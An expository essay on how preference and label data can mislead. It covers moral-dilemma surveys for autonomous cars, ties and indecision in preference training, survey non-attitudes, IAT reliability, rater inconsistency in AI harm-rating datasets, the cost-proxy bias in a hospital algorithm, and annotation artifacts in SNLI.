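A car that must hit either a man or a woman needs a further rule to follow an instruction to treat them equally. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the vague third answer with three rules that a car could follow: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. All three ignore personal features. The researchers asked 102 people nine questions each, one for each pairing of a rule with age, sex or social status.

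People chose the impartial answer 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. Some of the support for staying on course may come from people who dislike making a car swerve into someone, whatever they think about impartiality.

| Feature | Ignore it: Bigman and Gray's reworded answer | Ignore it: average of Paulo and colleagues' three rules | Most common slider setting |
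|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equality |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equality |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Not asked | Equality |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% | Spare the young |
| Crossing legally | At most 46.9% | Not asked | Spare the law-abiding |

Evidence from both sides indicates that most people want cars to ignore sex, fitness and social status. The evidence on age is unsettled. With Bigman and Gray's original wording, 77.3% wanted young and old treated equally, nearly twice the share in the later study. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the different wording may explain the gap, though their sample was also small.

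Whether the Moral Machine's data are adequate depends on the question. They can help a regulator who has already decided that cars should weigh personal features and wants to know which features the public would favor. They cannot show whether the public wants cars to weigh those features at all, and collecting another forty million choices of the same kind would not help.

### Priorities that no single case can show

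A third button does not help people who care about the pattern of decisions rather than any single one. Someone may want a car fleet to endanger men and women equally often over many accidents, but that preference does not determine whether a car should endanger a particular man or a particular woman. Flanigan and Si (2026) study such views in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, assuming that a person judges a whole decision rule by several weighted priorities.

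One of their examples has two goods and two recipients. Suppose a food bank has one parcel to give away on Monday and one on Tuesday, and the recipients are Ana, the respondent's sister, and Ben. The respondent gives a weight of 0.9 to making sure neither person goes without and 0.1 to helping family.

| Rule | Nobody goes without | Helps family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parcel each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
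| Both to Ana | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both to Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The respondent must now say who should get Monday's parcel. Fairness favours Ana if Tuesday's parcel will go to Ben, and favours Ben just as strongly if it will go to Ana. The respondent does not know which will happen, so the two considerations cancel and the slight preference for family determines the answer. The same is true for Tuesday's parcel. Software that learns from these answers will give Ana both parcels, for a total value of 0.10 when 0.95 was available.

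The fairness priority cannot be detected in the data. A respondent who cared only about family, but whose choices were much noisier, with a tenth of the sharpness, would produce exactly the same pattern of answers. Flanigan and Si prove that no method can recover the weight of such a priority from questions about single cases, however many answers it uses.

A milder form of the problem arises when the respondent wants Ana to get 55% of the parcels. Leaving Ana with nothing is then further from that goal than leaving Ben with nothing, so every answer slightly favours Ana, and the software again gives her all the parcels.

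These results assume that people who answer about Monday give equal weight to everything that might happen on Tuesday. A real respondent might remember giving Monday's parcel to Ana and give Tuesday's to Ben. The fairness priority would then affect the data, but software that treats each case separately would probably record the change as an inconsistency.

Asking people directly about the rule, such as whether Ana should get both parcels or each person should get one, avoids the problem in this small example. But real decision rules cover far too many cases to compare in full. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, turning the descriptions into formulas, and using comparisons only to estimate the weights. They have not tested this approach, and turning a sentence about fairness into a formula could easily introduce errors.

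### People who are torn

Some people can't choose between the options even in a single case. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, when nothing important separates the options, from conflict, when strong considerations support both. Their examples are a trolley that must hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and one that must hit either the respondent's mother or a thousand strangers. A forced choice records both as ordinary preferences.

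To see how common indecision is, they reread 20 interviews from an earlier study in which people decided who should receive a kidney. Eighteen participants showed some sign of it, such as arguing back and forth or saying the choice was hard. One, choosing between a patient with a dependent and one who would live longer, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

Flanigan and Si then simulated people choosing between candidates described by five features. Software estimated how much each feature mattered to a person, on the assumption that people answered by the Bradley–Terry formula. But the simulated people chose in some other way when they were undecided. The table shows how much value the learned rule lost, as a share of what was at stake.

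| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Loss in the worst single decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important feature that settled the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so forced answers may be good enough when an occasional bad decision does little harm. The worst cases are a concern in areas like kidney allocation, where each decision matters a great deal to someone.

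In a further simulation, people could answer "undecided". At a medium level of indecision, software that used these answers estimated the weights with an error of 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. Software that discarded them had an error of 0.34. The error was 0.16 even when people always chose and their answers fitted the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly. An "undecided" answer helps because it shows that the considerations nearly balance, while a choice shows only which option the person favours. Letting people also say whether they were torn or indifferent hardly improved the estimates.

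Forced answers did better only at the highest level of indecision, where "undecided" was so common that it carried little information. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some random error, but real raters might choose "undecided" to avoid thinking. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that this would reduce the benefit of offering the option. The software also chose its own questions, so the advantage could be smaller with a fixed list of questions.

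### Three explanations for an even split

Saravanan and colleagues calculate what share of people could have no real preference when the answer options don't include "neither". If 70% of anonymous forced answers favour response A, that share could be anything from zero to 60%. It would be 60% if 40% of people preferred A, nobody preferred B, and the rest picked at random.

An even split leaves still more open. Asking people twice and offering a third answer each reveal something different:

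| | Everyone wavers | Two settled camps | Nobody has a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers for A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| People who contradict themselves when asked twice | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| People who choose "neither" if they can | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A developer needs to both repeat questions and offer a third answer option. Without the third option, the data can't distinguish people who waver from people with no preference, and without repeated questions, they can't distinguish people who waver from camps with settled, opposing views. The developer needs these distinctions to decide whether to average the disagreement away, personalise the responses or ask a better question. In tests on synthetic data, software given only forced, anonymous answers chose the right action little better than chance, while software that also had data from repeated questions and a third option usually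 chose correctly.

The calculation assumes that people with no preference toss a fair coin, which makes forced answers look as informative as possible. Bigman and Gray's participants did not answer this way. If everyone who wanted equal treatment had tossed a coin, about 51% would have saved the women, but 87.7% did. When people with no preference tend to pick the same option, forced answers do not even show which option more people actually prefer.

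### Ties in preference training

Some developers let raters call two responses equal, then discard the ties before training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose developers dropped pairs of similar quality.

How developers handle ties affects the scores. Suppose 30 of 100 raters prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 call it a tie. If the developers drop the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula puts its score 1.1 points above B's. If the 60 raters who called a tie had tossed coins instead, A would have won about 60% of all the comparisons and led by 0.4. A model that the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 keeps the ties and treats each one as a case where the rater perceived a difference smaller than some threshold. When the threshold is estimated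 from the same answers, this model gives A a lead of 0.7.

Chen and colleagues built this model and a similar one into DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. Adding tied pairs to the training data made translations and summaries worse with ordinary DPO, but not with the new versions. However, they created the ties by pairing outputs that software had scored almost equally, so the experiment does not show what human raters mean by a tie. Both models treat a tie as a sign that two responses are close in quality, but a rater who is torn between a helpful answer and a safer one may mean something else by it.

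### Giving language models a questionnaire

Researchers also give language models forced choices, often from surveys written for people, to find out what values the models express. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that most such studies require the model to pick an option or give a score.

Researchers were already questioning this practice by 2024. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a test of models' cultural values, summarises the dispute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers looked close to random once they corrected for the order and labels of the options, but Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. Later studies have not settled whether forced choices make models' values look stronger or weaker than they are.

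In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how the answer options affect the common finding that models do not act on the values they state. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more, and ranked 16 values from the answers. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

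| Answers to questions about values | Answers to dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Two options | Varies widely; about 0.2 for the largest Llama 3.1 model |
| "Equal" and "depends" added | Two options | Generally higher; about 0.7 for the same model |
| "Equal" and "depends" added | "Equal" and "depends" added | Near zero or negative for many models |

Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers about values were "equal" or "depends" when the format allowed them. Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the rankings, which explains much of the table. Leaving out weak preferences about values gives a ranking that better predicts the choices models make in the dilemmas when they have to pick a side. But when models can also decline to choose in the dilemmas, some give too few decisive answers for a meaningful ranking. The low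 correlations in the last row are therefore poor evidence that models ignore their stated values.

Asking for a written answer instead of a rating can also change the results. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave models scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example during a natural disaster, and asked whether they endorsed the restriction. The models either gave a rating from 1 to 5 or wrote a paragraph, which another model then rated on the same scale. The two formats gave similar results for some models and very different ones for others. On 20 of the scenarios, no model's own ratings differed significantly from those of four human volunteers. The ratings of the paragraphs did differ significantly for nine of the eleven models, mostly because the paragraphs endorsed restrictions more often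 than the volunteers did.

That comparison is too small to show that the ratings matched human views. The rating scale also had a neutral midpoint, so a missing answer option cannot explain the difference between formats. Samway and colleagues rely mainly on the paragraphs because people usually talk to chatbots in open text. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both formats, partly because models may tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content.

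Researchers can also detect weak preferences without adding an option, by asking each question again with the answers in the opposite order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) did this with economic choices. When one option was better in every respect, the models chose it in both positions in all 1,260 pairs of questions. The weaker a model's preference between the options, the more often it picked the same position both times.

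## Checking that answers are stable: opinions formed on the spot

Even when a question offers a full set of answer options, many people who have no opinion will still give an interviewer an answer, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers can't detect this from a single answer, so they ask the same person the same question again once enough time has passed for the person to forget the first answer.

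### The same voters two years later

Researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that their answers about policy matched poorly from one interview to the next. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 expected from guessing. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the long dispute that followed, Smith (1981) puts the correlations between answers two years apart at 0.3 to 0.5.

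Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and everyone else picked a side at random each time. If people had really been changing their minds, the changes would have added up, and answers four years apart would have matched less well than answers two years apart. They matched about equally well. Converse's proposal also implied that anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their third answer should be unrelated to their second. This was almost exactly true of a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. Converse concluded that fewer than one in five Americans had a real opinion on it.

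Other surveys confirm that people offer opinions on subjects they know little about. Smith describes a 1956 study in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, in which 62% to 83% of people who did not know a basic fact about an issue still gave an opinion on it. This is weaker evidence of opinions formed on the spot than it may seem, because someone can sincerely want a balanced budget without knowing whether the budget is balanced.

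### How error hides a stable opinion

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the Michigan interviews and blamed nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers on vague questions. Achen pointed out that Converse had to revise the questions before asking members of Congress, because the simplistic wording made them hard to answer.

Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion, but each answer equals that opinion plus a random error. The reliability of the question is the share of the variation in answers that comes from opinions, and

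correlation between answers = correlation between opinions × reliability

If opinions have a variance of 1 and errors have a variance of 1.5, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 0.4. The answers then correlate at only 0.4, although nobody's opinion has changed. The correlation is still 0.4 after four years, because these errors do not build up. Achen's explanation therefore also predicts the pattern that Converse used to rule out changes of mind.

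In a simple case, Converse's test of the people who switched sides cannot separate the two explanations either. Take a question with two answers and an evenly divided public. In one population, 40% of people have a fixed opinion and 60% guess. In the other, everyone has a fixed opinion but gives the wrong answer 18.4% of the time.

| | Some people guess | Everyone makes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in two interviews | 70% | 70% |
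| Same answer in three interviews | 55% | 55% |
| People who switched, then repeated their second answer | 50% | 50% |
| Same answer in four interviews | 47.5% | 44.5% |

Converse had three interviews. With a fourth, he could have distinguished these populations, but only by a difference of three percentage points. The real questions had more than two answer options, so the Michigan data contain more information than the table does.

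Converse found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers about it, which suggests that the questions worked for people who had opinions. But interested people may also be better at working out what a vague question means. Achen found only slight differences in how well different parts of the public understood the questions. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which analyses surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, finds stable preferences at every level of political sophistication.

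Averaging answers to several questions is another way to reduce error. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many questions on the same broad subject, such as government involvement in the economy, and found preferences that were stable over time. In the example above, averaging ten questions would raise the correlation from 0.4 to 0.87 if they all measured the same opinion. However, it would rise by the same amount if 40% of people had firm views on all ten questions and the other 60% guessed every time. A high correlation therefore shows that some people have stable leanings, but not that everyone does. Averaging also measures a general leaning on the economy rather than an opinion on a specific question, such as who should build power stations.

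### People who know what they want and still vary

In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) argue that both sides missed the main cause. In each of 53 surveys, they asked one question twice, usually a choice between two invented candidates. On average, 23% of people changed their answer. Few people in such surveys seem to remember the first question. None of the 9,472 people in similar surveys by Clayton and colleagues mentioned seeing a repeat.

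Jenke and King then rewrote four flawed questions from a national election survey and randomly assigned people to the old or new wording. The new wording made no significant difference to how often people changed their answers, which is evidence against poor wording as the cause. They argue that people choose partly at random even when they know which option is better. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote for four offices. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of people did not do this. Some of them may have split their votes to hedge, which would not be random.

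The same rate of changed answers can come from different populations, which matters for how developers interpret preference data. If 23% of answers change when a question is repeated, 46% of people may be choosing at random between two options while the rest never change, or everyone may be picking their favourite 87% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula describes only the second population well.

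### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The way researchers ask a question can also change which option people seem to prefer. Suppose one lottery ticket has a 90% chance of winning $10 and another has a 30% chance of winning $30, so both are worth $9 on average. Many people choose the first ticket, yet demand a higher price to sell the second. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this pattern, which psychologists call a preference reversal, with similar bets in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 people put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so carelessness does not explain the pattern. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding, partly by using real money, but the reversals persisted.

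A common explanation is that setting a price makes people think about the size of the prize, while choosing makes them think more about the chance of winning. On this view, people construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind rather than looking up a ranking they already have.

Repeating a question may not expose the problem, because someone can consistently choose the safer of two bets while putting a higher price on the riskier one. Researchers have to ask in two ways that should produce the same ranking. A developer who collects both choices and scores can check whether each rater gives the higher score to the response they chose.

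Preferences formed on the spot can still be worth measuring. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that developers can reasonably train on it. But the 75% figure depends on the mix of contexts, just as the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of a candidate's promise depends on the mix of opponents. If the rater's choices vary because of the order of the responses or a trivial change in wording, the developer would not want a model to learn that variation.

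### Measuring attitudes by reaction time

Some psychologists tried to avoid these problems by not asking for opinions. Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. In its best-known version, people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share a key with unpleasant words. In another, the pairings switch. The score is the difference in average response time between the rounds, divided by a measure of how much that person's times vary. Many researchers interpret faster responses with the first pairing as an automatic preference for white people that the person might be unwilling to admit or unaware of.

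The scores are not very stable. In a 2020 review, Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between people's scores on two occasions at about 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the people who score in the top half the first time will score in the bottom half the second time. The scores are therefore too unreliable to measure how biased an individual is.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also find that IAT scores predict behaviour only weakly. Greenwald and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.24 in 2009 for studies of attitudes to Black and white people. Frederick Oswald and colleagues included more outcomes in 2013 and got about 0.15 for race and ethnicity. With a correlation of 0.24, about 58% of people with above-average scores would also show above-average bias in their behaviour. With 0.15, about 55% would, compared with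 50% if the test predicted nothing. In 2019 Benedek Kurdi and colleagues combined 217 research reports and found that the IAT and ordinary questionnaires each slightly improved predictions made with the other, although results varied widely between studies.

Some of this weakness could come from measurement error, as in Achen's account of the Michigan interviews. If the IAT and the measure of behaviour each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as 0.15. The test's defenders also argue that it is more useful for groups than for individuals. Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek warned in 2015 against using it to classify individuals, but argued that small effects can matter a lot when they affect many people or the same person repeatedly. Keith Payne and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the scores reflect places and situations more than individuals.

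The statistics support part of this defence. Suppose only 2% of the variation in scores is between counties. If researchers test 1,000 people in every county and then another 1,000, the two sets of county averages will correlate at about 0.95, even though the correlation for individuals is 0.5.

But a stable average can still measure the wrong thing. Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock argued in 2004 that people may respond faster to a stereotyped pairing because they know the stereotype, even if they reject it. Averaging would not remove the effect of that knowledge, so researchers need other evidence before calling a county's average a measure of prejudice.

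### Three scores for one greeting

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets of human ratings used in AI research. In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In the second, PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

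In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person had given different scores to exactly the same response to the same prompt. One rater scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified the 44 cases by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
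| Non-attitude | 25 | Nothing in the response to have a view about |
| Constructed preference | 14 | Good reasons for both a high and a low score |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A high score for an obvious failure |
| Real opinion, not yet settled | 1 | A moderate change on a political question |

These figures do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. The classification also relies on their judgment. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they could not imagine what preference a rater might have. PRISM raters saw several responses side by side at the start of a conversation, so a greeting's score may have depended on the other responses shown with it.

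PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, but the researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them to be equivalent. In those three pairs, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the average scores for these two prompts also differed, at 80 and 65. The second prompt mentioned maximising power output, which may have sounded less like sabotage, so some of the difference could be a reasonable response to the wording.

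### What removing inconsistent raters removes

For their best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance of the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

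Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than raters with above-median ratios. The researchers report that filtering out the less consistent raters shifts average harm ratings by more than 13 points and flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

Both effects look smaller in the details. The 13 points is the gap between the two halves of the raters, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters and labeled a prompt harmful if most of a panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, 17 labels flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%. The paper does not explain why the reported figure is larger, but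 it may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Some labels would probably flip with any random half of the raters too, since many of the prompts are borderline.

The ratio itself is a more serious problem. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should give different scores to prompts on the same theme. Imagine two raters who score five privacy prompts, from mildest to worst, and whose randomly picked scores have a variance of 900:

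| Rater | Scores | Variance | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers each prompt | 20, 40, 50, 70, 90 | 730 | 0.81 |
| Treats anything about privacy as dangerous | 85, 90, 90, 90, 95 | 12.5 | 0.01 |

A filter based on this ratio would remove the first rater before the second. This could also explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher. Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline prompts, and people who treat them all as harmful will have a higher average and less variation within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the high ratios as a sign of unstable judgments. Finding out which explanation is right would require showing raters the same prompt more than once.

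The filter could also remove people with minority views. It seems unlikely to exclude a particular demographic group, because age, sex, race, education, politics and several psychological traits barely predicted a rater's ratio. But it would remove people who see less harm in the prompts. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, although raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Seeing less harm can be a considered opinion, and a filter that mostly removes people who hold it will change the result even if every remaining rater is careful. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way produces better reward models.

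Methods that judge raters by their agreement with others carry a similar risk. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference. They estimate this preference from everyone's answers, score each rater by how often they match it, and give a unanimous comparison up to twice the weight of an evenly split one. They say that the true preference is a statistical tool and need not be the only correct answer. But a rater who always prefers short responses when most people prefer long ones would still get a low reliability score, despite answering consistently.

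### Steady answers to different questions

Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters understand the question. Suppose three people rate how "helpful" a chatbot's reply is to someone who has just lost a job. One looks for accurate information, another for emotional support and the third for practical next steps. If each gives the reply the same score each time, all three will pass a repeat test, even though they have answered three different questions.

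Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying view give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Without it, developers can misread disagreement between groups. Raters who want different things from a chatbot may need different responses, but if they want the same things and interpret "helpful" differently, the developer should fix the question.

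One way to detect this is to look for differential item functioning. Researchers match people from two groups by their overall scores, then compare how they rate a particular item. Suppose two groups both give an average of 60 across fifty responses, but one gives 80 to a sympathetic reply with no advice and the other gives it 45. The groups probably differ in how they interpret "helpful" or in how much they value sympathy. Asking raters to explain their scores in interviews can help determine which.

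This test works only if the groups read most of the other items the same way. If one group scores everything ten points lower because "helpful" sounds like higher praise in their language, matching people by overall score will hide the difference. Factor analysis, which identifies ratings that rise and fall together, can show whether "helpful" goes with "accurate" in one group and with "kind" in another. Both methods also require researchers to know which groups to compare, but people who read a word differently may not differ in age, nationality or anything else on record.

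Developers can check whether raters differ in what they count as "helpful" by also asking for separate scores for accuracy, kindness and practical advice, then seeing which one best predicts each rater's "helpful" score. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad criteria with specific ones like these. The developer then has to decide how much each criterion should count, which each rater had been deciding privately.

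## Checking what the label tracks: stand-in measures, dataset shortcuts and the rater's limited view

A label can be clearly defined and perfectly stable and still measure something other than the target. A hospital bill, for example, records what a patient's care cost, not how ill the patient was. Repeating the measurement will not expose the difference, so researchers need a second measure of the target, taken in another way, to look for cases where the two disagree.

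### Using cost to find the sickest patients

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so software helps choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product of this kind. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

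The software uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The hospital in the study automatically put patients with scores in the top 3% forward for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th percentile. The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, together with their bills, diagnoses and test results, so they could compare patients with similar scores.

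| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the cut-off for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Costs in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but it understated how sick Black patients were compared with White patients who had the same score. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of their spending went on surgery and specialists, and more went on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, jobs, child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

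A low bill can mean good health or poor access to care, so even a perfect prediction of cost would reproduce the gap. The usual test of such software compares its predictions with recorded outcomes, which would not have revealed the problem because the recorded outcome was also cost.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' judgment corrected little of this disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random draw among patients with the same scores.

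The researchers then trained three new versions of the software that differed only in the label:

| What the software predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

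Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, while the accuracy figures moved by only a few points. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients in that group of 3.7 million had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

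Choosing cost had some justification, since the programmes aim partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues report that the programmes mainly prevent health crises and do not reduce costs overall. The replacement label understates illness in people who rarely see a doctor, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a diagnosis, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. None of these labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme, and hospitals assume that the sickest patients would gain most.

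The fault was in the data format, specifically in which outcome the developers took from the records. No rater made a mistake, and nobody misread an instruction. The fault was unusually easy to repair because the diagnoses were in the same hospital's files.

### Sentences written to order

A collection procedure can also plant clues to the label in the items themselves. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. The instructions included this example:

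| | |
|---|---|
| Caption | Two dogs are running through a field. |
| Definitely true | There are animals outdoors. |
| Might be true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Definitely false | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

The labels in the example are right, and so are most labels in the dataset. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers relied on a few habits when writing the sentences. For a true sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For one that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose. For a false one, they used words such as "nobody" and "never", or said someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Length was also a clue to the label. Half of the sentences that might be true had nine words or more, while 60%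 of the true ones had seven or fewer.

Nobody would notice these habits by checking pairs one at a time, because each pair looks fine. Researchers find them with a partial-input test, which Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out in four steps:

1. Choose a part of each item that should not be enough to determine the label.
2. Delete everything else from both the training items and the test items.
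3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test items.

The result needs a baseline, usually the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues gave only the hypothesis to a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They also tested MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts.

| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
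|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, new kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

So a classifier could label two-thirds of SNLI correctly without the captions. Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, and *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that in six of them, a classifier given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label.

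Gururangan and colleagues next divided the test items into easy ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated how well models could draw inferences. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because items without an obvious clue may also be more difficult for a model that uses both sentences properly.

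### What a partial-input score does not prove

A high score on partial input shows that a model could ignore the rest, but not that a model given the full input does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models do this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose items that simple models could already label and rewrote the captions so that the correct label changed but the hypothesis stayed the same. In one item, the hypothesis describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original caption put her in a green field, and the new one puts her in the Sahara.

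A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep giving the old answer. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the original SNLI data, gave the new answer for about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items. A simple word-based model that saw both sentences did so for only 16%. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the caption, even though its training data did not require it. But it got only 42% right when the edit turned a sentence that might be true into one that had to be true.

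A low score proves even less, because a clue can lie in the combination of two parts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

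Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither word alone helps predict the label. A model that sees both words can get every label right without understanding any of the sentences.

SNLI contains naturally occurring examples of this. A stronger hypothesis-only model reached 70.1% accuracy, and adding only the last noun of the caption raised its accuracy to 74.6%. In one item that the model then got right, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". Children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it, so the model could predict a contradiction from a word that a person would find uninformative.

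Deleting the easy items can create new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a clue to the other two labels. Deletion would also remove good examples, such as those that correctly infer "animal" from "dog". Balancing the clues across labels should work better.

The fault in SNLI came mainly from its format, in which people wrote a sentence for a given label instead of labelling existing sentences. The instructions probably made it worse. Their example contains "animals" and "outdoors", two of the words most typical of true sentences in the dataset, and its neutral sentence has a purpose clause. Choosing different workers might not have helped much, because language models produce similar patterns when they write the data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*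 (2024) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI and tested them on sentences written by GPT-4. One scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences and 72% on SNLI's test set. GPT-4 may have picked up some of these patterns from SNLI.

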